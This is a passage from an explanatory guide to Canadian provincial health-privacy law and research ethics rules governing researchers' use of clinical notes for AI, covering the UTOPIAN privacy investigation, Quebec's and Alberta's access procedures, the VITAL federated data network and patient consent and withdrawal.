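- tell the custodian in writing, immediately, about any breach of these duties or of the agreement.

These duties restrict some common practices in AI research. A team that has finished its medication model cannot use the same summaries to predict which patients will return to hospital until an REB has approved that purpose as part of the plan. Under the regulation, the team can share the summaries with a researcher at another university only if the approved plan provides for it or if someone needs them to verify the research. A paper that quotes a striking passage from a note to show where the model went wrong could also identify the patient.

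If information is lost or stolen, the custodian that released it normally tells the patients. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario therefore advises custodians to include in their agreements a requirement that researchers report breaches promptly. The University of Toronto met this duty after the 2023 extraction but not after the 2018 one, and it attributed that failure to an oversight.

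It also broke one of the conditions in its research plan. The plan relied on posters in waiting rooms to tell patients about UTOPIAN and their right to opt out, and it required a coordinator to visit each practice regularly to check that the posters were up. The university stopped these visits in early 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. It asked the investigator to read "regularly" pragmatically, and argued that the visits had very little value because appointments had become virtual.

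Olijnyk accepted the early pause but not one that lasted years. If virtual care meant that patients were no longer coming to the waiting room, they were not seeing the posters, so the university should have asked the REB to approve a better way of telling them.

Olijnyk found no evidence that UTOPIAN had sold patients' information, which the complainants had suspected. The university said that it charged researchers fees only to recover the cost of services such as data extraction and analysis. Olijnyk also found that the university had used the information only for the purposes in its approved plan. Collecting whole charts still breached the agreements, because the REB had approved it but practices that signed before 2020 had not.

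### What UTOPIAN did with free text

The REB's approval also depended on the university separating identifying details from the data that researchers would see. UTOPIAN scanned typed notes for names, addresses, postal codes, health card numbers and similar details, and replaced each with a randomly assigned stand-in, called a proxy. The same person could have several proxies, so a patient named Margaret Singh might appear as Joan Ellis in the medication section of her record and as Ruth Cole in the allergy section.

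The university used random proxies rather than hashing, which always turns the same input into the same output. Someone who saw the same hashed output in two places could infer that both entries had the same original value. Random proxies prevent this, but they may make a record harder for a language model to interpret. If one person's name became Joan Ellis in one place and Ruth Cole in another, the model could take them for two people.

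To find the information in scanned documents, UTOPIAN first had to convert the images into searchable text using optical character recognition. It then replaced the identifying details in the extracted text with proxies and kept the original images in a secure area, apart from the research database.

Staff checked a sample of the results by hand before making the data available. Researchers never worked in the database, so staff compiled a dataset with new proxies for each project. They placed it in a secure online workspace called SAVE, where researchers could analyse the data but not export them. Before release, an administrator reviewed the dataset again and removed any data in groups of five or fewer. This rule suits tables, where a small group can reveal a person's identity, but it is hard to see how it would protect a patient whose progress note describes unique events.

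UTOPIAN also kept a linkage file that matched each patient's number in the practice's system with their number in UTOPIAN. The university needed the file to recognise returning patients at each extraction and to remove anyone who opted out. The file also let practices re-identify patients for approved studies. Identifying a patient from the two numbers required the practice's records, and researchers had access to neither the file nor those records. The complainants correctly said that the file existed, but the REB had approved it as part of the plan.

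The university described the data less carefully to doctors. The research data were coded under TCPS 2, because the linkage file was a key. But the university's 2021 letter called them "anonymized" as TCPS 2 defines the word, and quoted the definition in a footnote.

The university also gave different accounts of the scanned documents. In 2020 it told its REB that they could not be de-identified and that chart abstractors, people who extract facts from records for a study, would read them under confidentiality agreements. In an email that June, it told the practices that it would de-identify them. Its 2021 letter said that researchers with REB approval and signed confidentiality agreements might have access to them. During the investigation, the university described a system in which only authorised UTOPIAN personnel could access identifying information, and Olijnyk found no evidence to the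 contrary. These accounts may be consistent if the abstractors counted as authorised personnel, but a doctor who had read only the June email would not have expected anyone to read the scans in identifiable form.

Olijnyk did not determine whether the information was de-identified, because that would probably have required a study of how easily someone could re-identify the patients. The university's procedures appeared to follow its plan, but it had never done such a study and had assessed the risk as low without one. Olijnyk recommended that it do the study. According to the commissioner's case note, the investigation found no evidence to support the complainants' concerns about de-identification, which is much weaker than finding that the method worked. The guidelines that Olijnyk told the university to follow were written for structured data, so following them would not have fully established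 whether the free text was de-identified.

### When a hospital studies its own notes

A hospital that does its own research on its own notes releases them to nobody, so section 37 of PHIPA applies instead.

| | Hospital uses its own notes (section 37) | Hospital releases notes to a researcher (section 44) |
|---|---|---|
| Written application to the hospital | No | Yes |
| Research plan | Yes | Yes |
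| REB approval | Yes | Yes |
| Research agreement | No | Yes |
| Limits on use, publication, disclosure and contact with patients | Yes | Yes |

The hospital can give the notes to an agent, such as a staff doctor, to do the research on its behalf. Doctors who also have university appointments are harder to classify. An agent acts for the hospital's purposes, so a doctor who wants the notes for a personal academic project may be an outside researcher, even if that doctor wrote some of them. A team from both a hospital and a university should settle who is an agent before it starts. If it wrongly treats a release as the hospital's own use, it will lack the research agreement that a release requires.

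Section 37 also allows a hospital, without a research plan, to use patients' names and contact details to ask for their consent and to modify records to conceal their identities. The hospital in our example could therefore have its own staff remove identifying details from the 50,000 summaries before the university team saw them. If the result met PHIPA's strict definition of de-identified information, the team would need only ethics review under TCPS 2. However, software may not be able to de-identify free text reliably.

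### Is a standing database research at all?

The complainants mainly argued that running UTOPIAN was not research. If they were right, section 44 could not authorise it, and the university needed either patients' consent or some other legal basis. The university replied that UTOPIAN was itself a research project with an REB-approved plan, as well as a source of data for other projects.

PHIPA's definition of research supports arguments both for and against treating a database like UTOPIAN as research. The definition includes "the development, testing and evaluation of research", which might cover building a dataset for later studies. One of UTOPIAN's original purposes was to devise algorithms for collecting and de-identifying records, which looks like an investigation. The other two, creating a database and making data available, look more like running a service. The regulation also requires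 a plan to state how long the research will last and when the researcher will return or dispose of the information. UTOPIAN had no planned end. In its first application, it promised to destroy the data only if the project ended without an approved successor.

Olijnyk did not decide the question because UTOPIAN had stopped collecting records by then. But the decision describes section 44 as an awkward fit for a platform with no narrow purpose or end date, because its provisions suit separate, time-limited projects. The university's failures support that view. It had to keep nearly 600 practices informed about a changing plan and repeated approvals, and get their agreement to each important change.

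Olijnyk suggested section 45 as a better route. It lets custodians give personal health information, without consent, to a "prescribed entity". The regulation names four: the Canadian Institute for Health Information, ICES, the Pediatric Oncology Group of Ontario and Ontario Health. They receive the information to analyse the health system, for example to evaluate services or plan spending. The commissioner must approve each entity's privacy practices and review them every three years.

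A prescribed entity can also use the information for research, or release it to researchers, as if it were a custodian. A researcher who wants data from ICES still needs a plan, an REB's approval and an agreement, but deals with one holder instead of hundreds of practices. Custodians and patients also benefit from regular outside review of prescribed entities, whereas UTOPIAN was reviewed only after someone complained. Olijnyk's argument is strong on these points.

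However, custodians cannot use section 45 to release notes that document conversations in private, group, joint or family counselling sessions, a limit that Olijnyk did not discuss. Section 44 has no such exception. A family doctor's chart may well include these notes, so a prescribed entity that wanted whole charts would need a way to remove them before the charts left the practice, which is difficult in free text. An organisation also cannot make itself a prescribed entity, because the province has to add it to the regulation.

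Researchers can also seek notes from Ontario's provincial electronic health record, which Ontario Health maintains. If more than one custodian contributed the information, the minister of health can direct Ontario Health to release it to a researcher after consulting an advisory committee. The usual research conditions still apply.

### What became of UTOPIAN and POPLAR

UTOPIAN stopped extracting records in early 2023. With its REB's approval, the university kept supplying data from the existing database to researchers until February 2024, when it paused all activity. It told the commissioner's office that it would apply to the REB for permission to use the archived data.

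Because of the pause, Olijnyk closed the file without sending it to adjudication, the stage at which the commissioner's office could have issued an order. The decision instead recommended that the university find better ways to notify patients, test its de-identification, secure valid agreements with every practice and be more open with them, and gave it six months to report back. A week after the decision, the University of Toronto welcomed the findings in its *Response to the Information and Privacy Commissioner's Report on UTOPIAN* (2024) and said that it was studying the recommendations. It promised to make any necessary changes to "future projects" but did not say what would happen to the records it already held on 600,000 patients.

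The University of Toronto now runs a different family medicine network, UPLEARN, which its web page describes as a "living laboratory" for clinical and health services research. Its interests still include AI. In March 2025 the university announced that UPLEARN's council had approved a $100,000 project to lay the groundwork for automating family doctors' workflow.

POPLAR, the intended successor to UTOPIAN's database, brings together networks from six university departments of family medicine and the Alliance for Healthier Communities, whose members include community health centres. The University of Toronto's REB approved changing UTOPIAN's name to POPLAR in April 2021, before the new database existed. Patients could therefore read on the University of Toronto's *POPLAR patient information poster* that their clinic was providing data to the "POPLAR Data Platform", with UTOPIAN as local coordinator.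 This early use of the name also makes it hard to tell when the new database began. Doctors could already sign up by filling out a consent form and a short survey, according to AFHTO's *Primary Care Ontario Practice-based Learning and Research Network (POPLAR)*, an undated page that still lists UTOPIAN as a member.

Queen's University took over the project, and its REB approved POPLAR in November 2023. The database was not yet running when Olijnyk issued the decision six months later. Queen's had contacted the commissioner's office on its own initiative and supplied the research plan and the approval. Olijnyk sent Queen's the decision and asked it to consider whether POPLAR belonged under section 44 or section 45.

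The Alliance for Healthier Communities reports that it has since signed a data-sharing agreement and that its members' records are now going to POPLAR. Queen's University's *EON & POPLAR*, which lists UPLEARN in UTOPIAN's place, describes a plan to combine the records of more than 1.5 million patients, over twice as many as in UTOPIAN.

The Alliance for Healthier Communities (2023) told its members in a leaflet that its agreement with POPLAR would follow the same protocols as those with the Canadian Institute for Health Information and ICES. Those two organizations are prescribed entities, but POPLAR is not on the regulation's list, so a similar agreement does not give it the same legal authority. If POPLAR receives identifiable records for research without consent, it needs to satisfy section 44, with all the practical difficulties that UTOPIAN had.

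The leaflet also promises that the data are always de-identified, with an encrypted code for each client. In the University of Toronto's *Frequently asked questions*, UPLEARN defines de-identification as removing direct identifiers such as names, full birth dates and addresses, and concludes that the data can no longer identify the patient. PHIPA's stricter definition, as noted earlier, also covers details that could identify the patient indirectly. A progress note with no name in it can still contain several such details, so a practice that releases it under the looser definition may be releasing personal health information.

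## How do the rules differ outside Ontario and across provincial borders?

Each province regulates its own hospitals, so a research plan that satisfies PHIPA doesn't give a researcher a right to notes in Montreal or Calgary. TCPS 2 is the same across the country, so every REB applies the same six conditions before it lets researchers use identifiable notes without consent. The provincial statutes differ on who makes the decision, what the researcher has to show and whether the hospital can refuse.

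### Four provinces compared

The table assumes that a researcher wants identifiable notes from a hospital and does not plan to ask the patients for consent.

| | Quebec | Alberta | British Columbia | Manitoba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main statute for hospital notes | Act respecting health and social services information | Health Information Act | Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act | Personal Health Information Act |
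| Who authorises access | The head of the researcher's own institution, or Santé Québec for outside researchers | The custodian | The head of the public body that holds the notes | The approving committee, then the trustee |
| Is an REB's approval enough? | No | No, but the researcher cannot apply to the custodian without it | No. The research section does not mention REBs, though TCPS 2 requires one | No. Some requests also need a provincial privacy committee's approval |
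| Can the study go ahead without consent? | Yes, if requiring consent is unreasonable and the project's public interest outweighs the effect on privacy | Yes, if the REB finds that seeking consent is unreasonable, impractical or not feasible | Yes. The research section has no test for this | Yes, if seeking consent is unreasonable or impractical |
| Agreement or privacy assessment | Both | Agreement with the custodian | Agreement with the public body, which must also assess the privacy effects of new projects | Agreement with the trustee |
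| May the notes leave the province? | Yes, if the assessment finds that they would have adequate protection | Yes, under a written agreement that leaves the custodian in control | The research section sets no provincial limit | The Act sets no limit, but the provincial committee does |

HDRN Canada's website is a convenient place to start because it reproduces much of the statutory text, but its table is partly out of date. It still lists Alberta's Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act, which the province replaced in June 2025 with separate statutes on access and privacy. This change matters little for hospital notes, since Alberta's Health Information Act governs those. The table also cites Quebec's current Act as a bill, although it has since passed.

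### Quebec's new Act

Quebec has the newest of the four statutes, the *Act respecting health and social services information* (Parliament of Québec, 2023). Most of it took effect on 1 July 2024, according to the Gouvernement du Québec's *Entrée en vigueur de la Loi sur les renseignements de santé* (2024), but a few provisions had later dates. The law firm Fasken lists the date for each section in its annotated copy, *Loi sur les renseignements de santé et de services sociaux annotée*.

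The Parliament of Québec's *An Act to reduce bureaucracy, increase state efficiency* (2026), which received assent on 2 April 2026, has already amended the health-information Act along with dozens of other laws. Its explanatory notes describe a reorganisation of government, including the merger of two provincial health institutes, and mention no change to how researchers get access to records.

The 2023 Act covers information about a person's health or care that allows someone to identify that person, "even indirectly". A hospital that replaces the names on its discharge summaries with codes is therefore still handling information that the Act protects. If a researcher can do the work with notes that do not directly identify patients, the Act requires the researcher to use them in that form. Text that meets Quebec's separate regulation on anonymization is treated differently.

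Who authorises the researcher depends on where the researcher works. A presentation by CHU Sainte-Justine (2026), a children's hospital in Montreal, describes the legal basis for access as the patient's consent and the status of the person asking. Under the Act, researchers are "attached" to a public health institution if they practise their profession in a centre that it operates, or if they do research on its behalf under a contract of employment or services. Researchers can be attached in the same way to some private hospitals and to bodies named in a schedule to the Act. A doctor on staff at a Montreal hospital is attached, but a computer scientist at a Montreal university who has no such tie to a hospital ordinarily is not.

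An attached researcher who wants notes without patients' consent goes through these steps:

1. The researcher writes to the person with the highest authority at their own institution. The request must include a detailed description of the project, a privacy impact assessment and the decision of an ethics committee that the health minister has formed or designated. The description has to list all the information the project needs and any records the researcher plans to link.
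2. The head of the institution consults every body that holds the information. Each has 10 days to comment.
3. The head decides whether it is unreasonable to require consent, whether the project's objective outweighs the effect on patients' privacy, and whether the security measures are suitable.
4. The researcher signs an agreement with their own institution, which sends copies to the bodies it consulted and to the Commission d'accès à l'information, Quebec's privacy regulator.
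5. The bodies that hold the notes hand them over.

A privacy impact assessment is a written analysis of how a project could affect the privacy of the people in the data and how the team will reduce those risks. Quebec requires the assessment to be proportionate to the sensitivity and quantity of the information, its purpose and the medium that stores it. A request for thousands of discharge summaries would therefore need a long assessment.

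The last step differs most from Ontario, where a hospital can turn down a study that an REB has approved. In Quebec, if an authorisation covers a hospital's notes, the hospital "must communicate the information to the researcher". It can object during the 10 days, but the head of the researcher's institution decides.

This arrangement suits studies that draw on many hospitals. The form used by the Institut Philippe-Pinel (2024), a psychiatric hospital in Montreal, says researchers need to make only one request per project, to their own institution, whoever holds the data. UTOPIAN, by contrast, had to get valid agreements from nearly 600 practices. The drawback is that the person who weighs patients' privacy against the project may run the institution that gains grants and publications from it. The hospital that treated the patients and has to answer their complaints can only comment.

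The Act provides some protection against a head who approves requests too easily. The Commission receives every agreement and an annual report from each institution, and the minister must publish the number of requests accepted and refused each year. But the Commission does not have to approve an agreement before the researcher receives the notes, so it would most likely discover a bad decision only afterward. A head who later suspects that a researcher is breaking the agreement can revoke the authorisation "without delay or formality". The agreement must set a period for keeping the information and require the researcher to report its destruction, but the research provisions do not mention models already trained on it.

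The REB and the head may thus decide separately whether the study needs consent. The REB considers under TCPS 2 whether seeking consent is impossible or impracticable, and the head considers under the Act whether requiring it is unreasonable. The team can proceed without consent only if both agree. A Montreal doctor who wants to study their own hospital's notes also needs the head's authorisation and a research agreement, whereas an Ontario hospital that studies its own notes does not need the agreement.

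### Researchers outside Quebec's health institutions

Researchers who are not attached apply to a research access centre. The Gouvernement du Québec's *Décret 1314-2024* (2024) gave that role to Santé Québec, the agency that runs the public health network. According to a ministerial order (Gouvernement du Québec, 2024), two university hospital centres, one in Montreal and one in Quebec City, helped it until 1 December 2024.

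These researchers submit the same documents, and Santé Québec applies the same criteria, consults the hospitals and signs the agreement. However, the hospital sends the notes to Santé Québec, which prepares a file or an analysis for the researcher. Santé Québec must destroy what it collected once the project ends. The difference between a file and an analysis matters to an AI team. A table of medication changes from Santé Québec would help a team count them, but it would be no use for training a model to read discharge summaries. The project description should therefore explain why the team needs the text itself.

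*Processus de demande d'autorisation*, a flow chart from Quebec's health ministry (MSSS), shows a third route for some researchers at Quebec public bodies. They apply to the province's statistics institute, the Institut de la statistique du Québec, but only for information that the government has designated for release there. The institute's *Governance* reports that the Commission approved the institute's rules for this information in August 2023. A university researcher who wants discharge summaries would apply to the institute if the government had designated those summaries, and otherwise to Santé Québec.

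Patients can also refuse to let unattached researchers see their information, either altogether or for particular research themes. They cannot refuse attached researchers, except to stop them from using the record to recruit the patient for a study. A Montreal patient who objects to AI research could therefore keep a Toronto university's team from seeing their discharge summary, but not a doctor at a Montreal hospital who was building the same model.

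The Act's supporters hoped it would speed up research. *Centres d'accès aux données de santé* (2023), a comparison of data-access centres commissioned by Montréal InVivo, which promotes the city's life sciences, expected the Act to give researchers efficient and agile access. The minister's annual report must include processing times for requests, which can be used to check whether this happens. The ministry's guide for health workers, MSSS's *Guide de référence Renseignements de santé et de services sociaux* (2025), has a chapter covering both attached and unattached researchers.

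### Alberta, British Columbia and Manitoba

Alberta gives the ethics board more legal power than Ontario does. A researcher submits a proposal to an REB that the province has designated. The board considers whether the researcher should have to ask patients for consent, whether the public interest in the research substantially outweighs the public interest in privacy, whether the researcher is qualified and whether the safeguards are adequate. If the board is not satisfied on any of these points, the researcher cannot apply to the hospital.

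After that, the custodian can still refuse. If it agrees, it must impose the board's proposed conditions and may add its own. When the board has called for consent, the custodian can release only the notes of patients who consent. The researcher signs an agreement that, among other things, lets the custodian inspect the researcher's premises. If the notes will leave Alberta, the province's regulation requires a written agreement that keeps them under the custodian's control, addresses the risks and lets the custodian check compliance.

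British Columbia has no general health-information statute of the Ontario kind. Its public hospitals follow the province's law on freedom of information and privacy, while private clinics come under a separate law for the private sector. HDRN Canada reproduces section 35 of the public-sector law, which allows a public body to disclose personal information for research on these conditions:

- the research needs information in identifiable form, or the privacy commissioner has approved its purpose;
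- nobody uses the information to contact people about taking part;
- any linkage of records does no harm to the people they describe and clearly benefits the public;
- the head of the public body has approved conditions on security, on removing identifiers as early as is reasonable, and on any later use in identifiable form;
- the recipient has signed an agreement to follow those conditions.

Section 35 does not require REB review or proof that the researcher could not have sought consent. On its own, it looks like the most permissive of the four laws. But a university or hospital team in British Columbia must still convince its REB that seeking consent is impracticable, because TCPS 2 requires this. A company outside the federal agreement would have to meet the same test only if the hospital required it, as a careful hospital should.

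The condition about removing identifiers early is harder to meet for notes than for tables. Under a 2018 policy from the province's health ministry, quoted by HDRN Canada, de-identifying free text and other unstructured data can include redacting or severing passages. The policy distinguishes full anonymization from partial de-identification, which removes the direct identifiers and only manages the rest. Partially de-identified records remain personal information, so the ministry needs legal authority to release them. The ministry also relies on a Data Stewardship Committee to approve disclosures of some of its own data.

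Manitoba calls its custodians "trustees". HDRN Canada lists two approvals for research there, one from an REB and one from a provincial health information privacy committee. The committee deals mainly with records that the government and its agencies hold, so a researcher who wants only one hospital's summaries should ask the trustee whether the committee has a role. Approval depends on whether the research is important enough to justify the intrusion on privacy, whether it needs identifiable information, whether consent is unreasonable or impractical to obtain, and whether the safeguards are adequate. The researcher then signs an agreement with the trustee. If the project involves direct contact with patients, the trustee must get their consent before releasing more than their names and addresses.

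### The other provinces and territories

Most of the remaining jurisdictions have requirements close to Ontario's, including ethics review and an agreement. Saskatchewan requires review by an ethics committee that the minister has approved, an agreement, and the trustee's opinion that the project is not contrary to the public interest, even when patients have expressly consented. New Brunswick lets custodians use and disclose de-identified information for any purpose. Nova Scotia's statute does not apply to de-identified information, and Yukon places no limit on non-identifying information. In the Northwest Territories, a custodian may not disclose identifiable information if non-identifying information would be adequate. Prince Edward Island defines de-identified information by whether someone could "readily" ascertain the patient's identity from it. Newfoundland and Labrador has a separate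 statute on research ethics. HDRN Canada lists no dedicated health-privacy statute for Nunavut.

### How a note can change status at the border

The rules above apply to identifiable notes, but the provinces define "identifiable" differently. A discharge summary with the name and number removed might still describe the only veterinarian in a small town, who was burned in a barn fire. Anyone who had read the local newspaper could identify the patient.

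In Ontario the summary is still personal health information, and the phrase "even indirectly" in Quebec's law leads to the same result. In Alberta, information is non-identifying if nobody can readily ascertain the person's identity "from the information". A hospital could argue that the summary passes this test, since a reader would also need the newspaper to identify the patient. Alberta custodians may use and disclose non-identifying information for any purpose, and the Health Information Act defines research as work that needs identifying information. If the argument succeeded, the Act's research procedure would not apply to the summary.

 

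A hospital would be unwise to rely on that argument for free text. An REB would probably class the summary as indirectly identifying under TCPS 2, and the patient's neighbours could recognise the story whichever definition the hospital chose.

### The same summaries from Toronto, Montreal and Calgary

Suppose the university team from the earlier example is in Toronto and now wants its 50,000 discharge summaries to come from three hospitals, one each in Toronto, Montreal and Calgary. It plans to keep them all on its own server. Nobody on the team works for the Montreal hospital, and the team will not seek patients' consent.

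| | Toronto hospital | Montreal hospital | Calgary hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics decision | An REB that meets PHIPA's membership rules | A committee that Quebec's health minister has formed or designated | An REB that Alberta has designated |
| What the team submits | Written application, research plan, REB's decision | Written request, project description, privacy impact assessment, committee's decision | Proposal to the REB, then an application to the custodian with the REB's response |
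| Who authorises access | The hospital | Santé Québec, after consulting the hospital | The custodian of the hospital's records |
| Agreement | With the hospital | With Santé Québec, which copies it to the hospital and the Commission | With the custodian, including terms for notes held outside Alberta |
| Can the hospital refuse? | Yes | No, it can only comment | Yes, if it is the custodian |

The Montreal request needs extra work because the summaries would leave Quebec. The Act has no lighter procedure for transfers to other Canadian provinces, so Toronto counts as a destination outside Quebec. The privacy impact assessment must examine how sensitive the summaries are, why the team wants them, how it will protect them and what law applies in Ontario. Santé Québec can authorise the transfer only if the assessment shows that the summaries would be adequately protected. Ontario's detailed health-privacy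 statute should help, but the team still has to show that the protection is adequate.

The team could avoid applying to Santé Québec by recruiting a doctor at the Montreal hospital to lead the Quebec part of the study. That doctor would apply to the head of the hospital instead, but would have to be properly responsible for the work. The transfer would still have to be assessed if the summaries went to Toronto.

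PHIPA also allows an Ontario custodian to disclose information to someone outside the province if the Act otherwise permits the disclosure, so a Calgary researcher can apply to a Toronto hospital for notes under section 44.

Once the team has all three sets of notes, it has to follow the conditions attached to each. If the Quebec agreement requires the team to destroy the Montreal summaries after two years and the others allow three, the team must be able to find and delete those summaries while keeping the rest. If it wants to match the summaries with pharmacy records, it needs to have described that linkage in its original Quebec request. The simplest precaution is to store each hospital's notes separately and label them by source, even if the model trains on all of them.

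Canadian Healthcare Technology's *St. Mike's research platform to expand across Canada* (2026) reports that privacy standards in data-sharing agreements are so high that researchers sometimes give up. One way around this is to leave the records in each province and run the analysis there.

### VITAL and the national AI strategy

In June 2026 the federal government announced $100 million for a network built on that idea, as part of its national strategy, *AI for All*. The network, VITAL, is a hospital data platform run from St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. The Government of Canada (2026) says it will be the country's largest hospital data network. The first phase connects 160 hospitals in Ontario, Alberta and Quebec that serve over 20 million people. Earlier funding included up to $30 million from the federal government and about $24.5 million from the Canada Foundation for Innovation. Unity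 Health Toronto's *$100-million awarded to health data platform founded by St. Michael's Hospital physicians* (2026) puts the total from all sources at over $210 million.

VITAL grew out of GEMINI, an Ontario network led by the physicians Fahad Razak and Amol Verma, who also lead the new platform. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology, GEMINI has gathered data on three million hospital stays, and one study credited programs based on its research with saving 50,000 bed days at 21 hospitals over 18 months. The University of Toronto's *Vital near real-time health data for Trials, Artificial Intelligence* lists clinical trials, AI and observational research as the expanded platform's purposes.

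The platform uses what its leaders call federated analytics. Quebec's data will be stored at McGill University and Alberta's at the University of Calgary. Software analyzes each province's data in turn and combines the results, so patient records do not cross a border. To calculate an average length of stay, for example, each province would need to send only its total days and number of stays. To train a model, the software would send it to each province, adjust it on the records there and send the adjusted parameters on.

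#### Does it include free text?

None of the public announcements mentions clinical notes. Canadian Healthcare Technology reports that GEMINI has collected vital signs, bloodwork and medication orders, and the federal government says that VITAL will add medical imaging. The official phrase "electronic health data" is broad enough to cover notes, so the platform might include them later. For now, a team that wants discharge summaries should expect to make the three separate requests described above rather than rely on VITAL.

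If VITAL took in clinical notes, each province would have to decide, under its own definition of "identifiable", whether its method of removing identifiers worked well enough on text.

#### Who governs access?

The federal government says that each province and territory will keep ownership and oversight of its hospital data. A separate platform under Indigenous governance will link to VITAL's hospital data. Unity Health Toronto says VITAL's role is to connect provincial data hubs. At VITAL's launch, a speaker promised to protect privacy "while respecting provincial oversight" (Unity Health Toronto, *Healthcare leaders across Canada gather at St. Michael's for launch of Vital*, 2026).

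The announcements do not name the body that will decide on an individual researcher's request. A decision is still needed when the data stay in place, because the provincial statutes regulate the use of information as well as its transfer. Quebec's Act forbids any use of information that could identify someone, even indirectly, unless the patient expressly consents or the Act allows it. A Toronto researcher who ran a model on records at McGill would therefore need authorisation in Quebec if those records could still identify anyone.

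How the provincial rules apply to VITAL's records depends on what VITAL means by "de-identified". The federal government uses that word, while Canadian Healthcare Technology calls the records "anonymized", a stricter claim under TCPS 2. A file could meet Alberta's test for non-identifying information and still fall under Quebec's Act.

More provinces may soon have to answer these questions. Unity Health Toronto says that seven other provinces and territories, including British Columbia and Manitoba, have expressed interest in joining the network. In June 2026, Razak expected it to be fully national by the end of the year. The federal Bill S-5 is directed at technology vendors, so it would not settle which researchers may use the data.

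#### What do critics object to?

In *Health data is the cornerstone of the government's new AI strategy*, Regier and Nestor (2026) support sharing health data but doubt, on two technical grounds, that VITAL's design protects privacy as well as its promoters suggest.

The first concerns the data. More than 25 years ago, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that city, sex and date of birth were enough to re-identify about half the people in a dataset without names. Since then, data breaches and commercial databases have made far more information available for matching. The article cites a breach of Alberta's voter registry that exposed the names and addresses of nearly three million people. The registry held no health information, but someone could use it to put names to health records that lack them. A dataset that was safe when a hospital released it may therefore become identifiable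 years later.

The other objection is to federated analysis. Keeping the records in each province protects them from being copied, but the model that travels between provinces has learned from them. Regier and Nestor cite research showing that a model's parameters can reveal its training data, and in some cases allow it to be fully reconstructed. If so, a province could keep every record and still send patients' information across the border in the model. That would also raise a legal question in Quebec, where the rules on sending information outside the province apply to anything that could identify a patient.

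This objection matters more for some uses than for others. An average or a count from thousands of hospital stays reveals little about any one patient, so the risk is small for much of the work GEMINI has done. The risk is greater for a large model trained on detailed records, and would be greater still if VITAL added notes, which can contain unusual facts about a single person.

Supporters of the platform can cite a 2022 expert group as evidence that leaving data scattered does harm. The group, quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology, examined the COVID-19 pandemic and concluded that with a stronger health data foundation, "lives would have been saved". Regier and Nestor would not dispute that connecting data is worthwhile, but they want provinces to require independent testing against privacy attacks before they join, and to repeat it as new methods of re-identification appear. In its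 announcement, the federal government promises strict governance and compliance with federal and provincial standards, but does not mention such testing.

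## What say do patients and Indigenous communities have?

When an REB waives the consent requirement under Article 5.5A, patients may still be told about the study, be able to opt out, or rely on a preference they recorded earlier. A hospital can also ask patients for broad consent to future research. First Nations, Inuit and Métis communities have a separate say under TCPS 2, which they keep even when individual consent is waived.

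### Notice, opt-outs and recorded preferences

| Form | What it can do for notes already written | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | Tells patients about the study before researchers get the notes | Gives them no power unless they can also object |
| Opt-out | Lets the hospital take a patient's notes out before release | Misses everyone who never hears of it |
| Preference recorded earlier | Obliges the hospital and the researchers to leave the notes out | Few patients have recorded one |
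| Broad consent | Covers old notes only if someone contacts the patients and asks | Contacting them may be impracticable |

*Alternatives to project-specific consent for access to personal information for health research*, a paper on a public dialogue, notes that opt-outs usually come with some form of notification. An opt-out does little for patients who don't know about it, as the UTOPIAN case showed, where waiting-room posters went unchecked.

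If a patient's refusal is already on file, the hospital must remove that patient's notes before releasing the rest. The Panel on Research Ethics makes no exception for studies that would lose accuracy as a result.

Few patients use their right to express wishes about who receives their health information. Alberta's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner (OIPC) commissioned an online survey of 2,016 residents in September 2024, and 51% knew they had this right (*Health Information Act Public Engagement Survey*, 2024). Only 16% of that group had used it, or about 8% of everyone surveyed. Most of those who had used it found it easy, so the obstacles seem to be not knowing about the right and having no reason to use it.

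People who expect to lose the capacity to decide can write a research directive, which records their wishes about future research, including the use of their information after death. The Panel on Research Ethics advises them to make the directive specific and update it periodically, and tells researchers to interpret ambiguous wording narrowly.

### Broad consent to future research

Broad consent is consent to future research that nobody can yet describe in detail. It always has limits, such as a field of study, a disease or a ban on use by private industry. TCPS 2 forbids blanket consent, which typically has no limits.

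Article 3.13 of TCPS 2 lists what researchers should tell people, as appropriate to the project. The list includes how identifiable the stored data will be, what types of research may follow, who governs the repository, whether researchers not bound by TCPS 2 might receive the data, and how far people can withdraw. People should be able to agree to one study while refusing to have their data stored for later ones.

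Under the Panel on Research Ethics' *Broad consent* guidance, researchers need REB review but no new consent if a new study fits the terms of the participants' broad consent. If the study falls outside those terms and the data are identifiable, researchers must ask the participants for consent or satisfy Article 5.5A. If a participant refused future use, or the consent form promised there would be none, researchers must not use the data for future research or contact the person to ask again.

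Broad consent doesn't fit clinical notes well, because TCPS 2 describes it as applying to data collected for research, and clinicians write notes for care. A hospital could ask new patients at registration whether researchers may store copies of their notes. But it would have to find past patients and ask them about ten years of existing discharge summaries, the task that led the university team to seek a waiver.

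The rules also give hospitals a reason not to ask patients whether their notes may be used in research. A hospital must respect every refusal it receives, but it can still seek a waiver of consent for all its patients if it never asks them. An REB could counter this by asking why a hospital that expects regular research requests has no way to record patients' preferences.

Chapter 3 of TCPS 2 requires REB review to create a data repository, but the Panel's guidance treats a repository as infrastructure that needs no REB approval. Under the guidance, the board still reviews the collection of data for the repository, the consent process and each later study.

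### Withdrawing after researchers have the notes

Participants who consented can withdraw at any time and ask researchers to withdraw their data. The Panel on Research Ethics accepts that withdrawing data may be impossible once researchers have anonymized them and added them to a pool, or published the results. Researchers should explain these limits when seeking consent, and must justify to the REB any method that rules out withdrawing data.

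When an REB waives consent, patients have no consent to withdraw. Article 5.5A protects preferences they "previously expressed", but it is unclear whether that includes an objection made after the hospital has released the notes. The hospital can resolve this in its research agreement by requiring the researchers to delete a patient's notes on request.

Whether patients can withdraw their notes from a study depends on how the hospital prepared them. If a summary is labelled "Patient 0417" and the hospital holds the key, it can tell the research team which file to delete. If the hospital destroyed the key, nobody may be able to find the right summary. Anonymization therefore protects patients from identification better than keeping a key does, but it can prevent them from withdrawing.

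Patients' notes are harder to recall the more widely copies have been shared. With controlled access, recipients sign an agreement, so the repository's staff can at least know who holds the data. With open access, anyone may have downloaded the data, which is one reason the Panel restricts open repositories to non-identifiable data. Removing a patient's influence from a model already trained on the notes is even harder.

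### When notes identify a community

Research can harm a group even when nobody can identify its members. In British Columbia, members of Nuu-chah-nulth communities gave blood for research on rheumatic disease and protested vigorously when researchers used it for genetic research without authorization. In Chapter 9 of TCPS 2, the Panel on Research Ethics cites this case, research that stigmatized whole communities, and First Nations' fears that access to health data could enable government surveillance.

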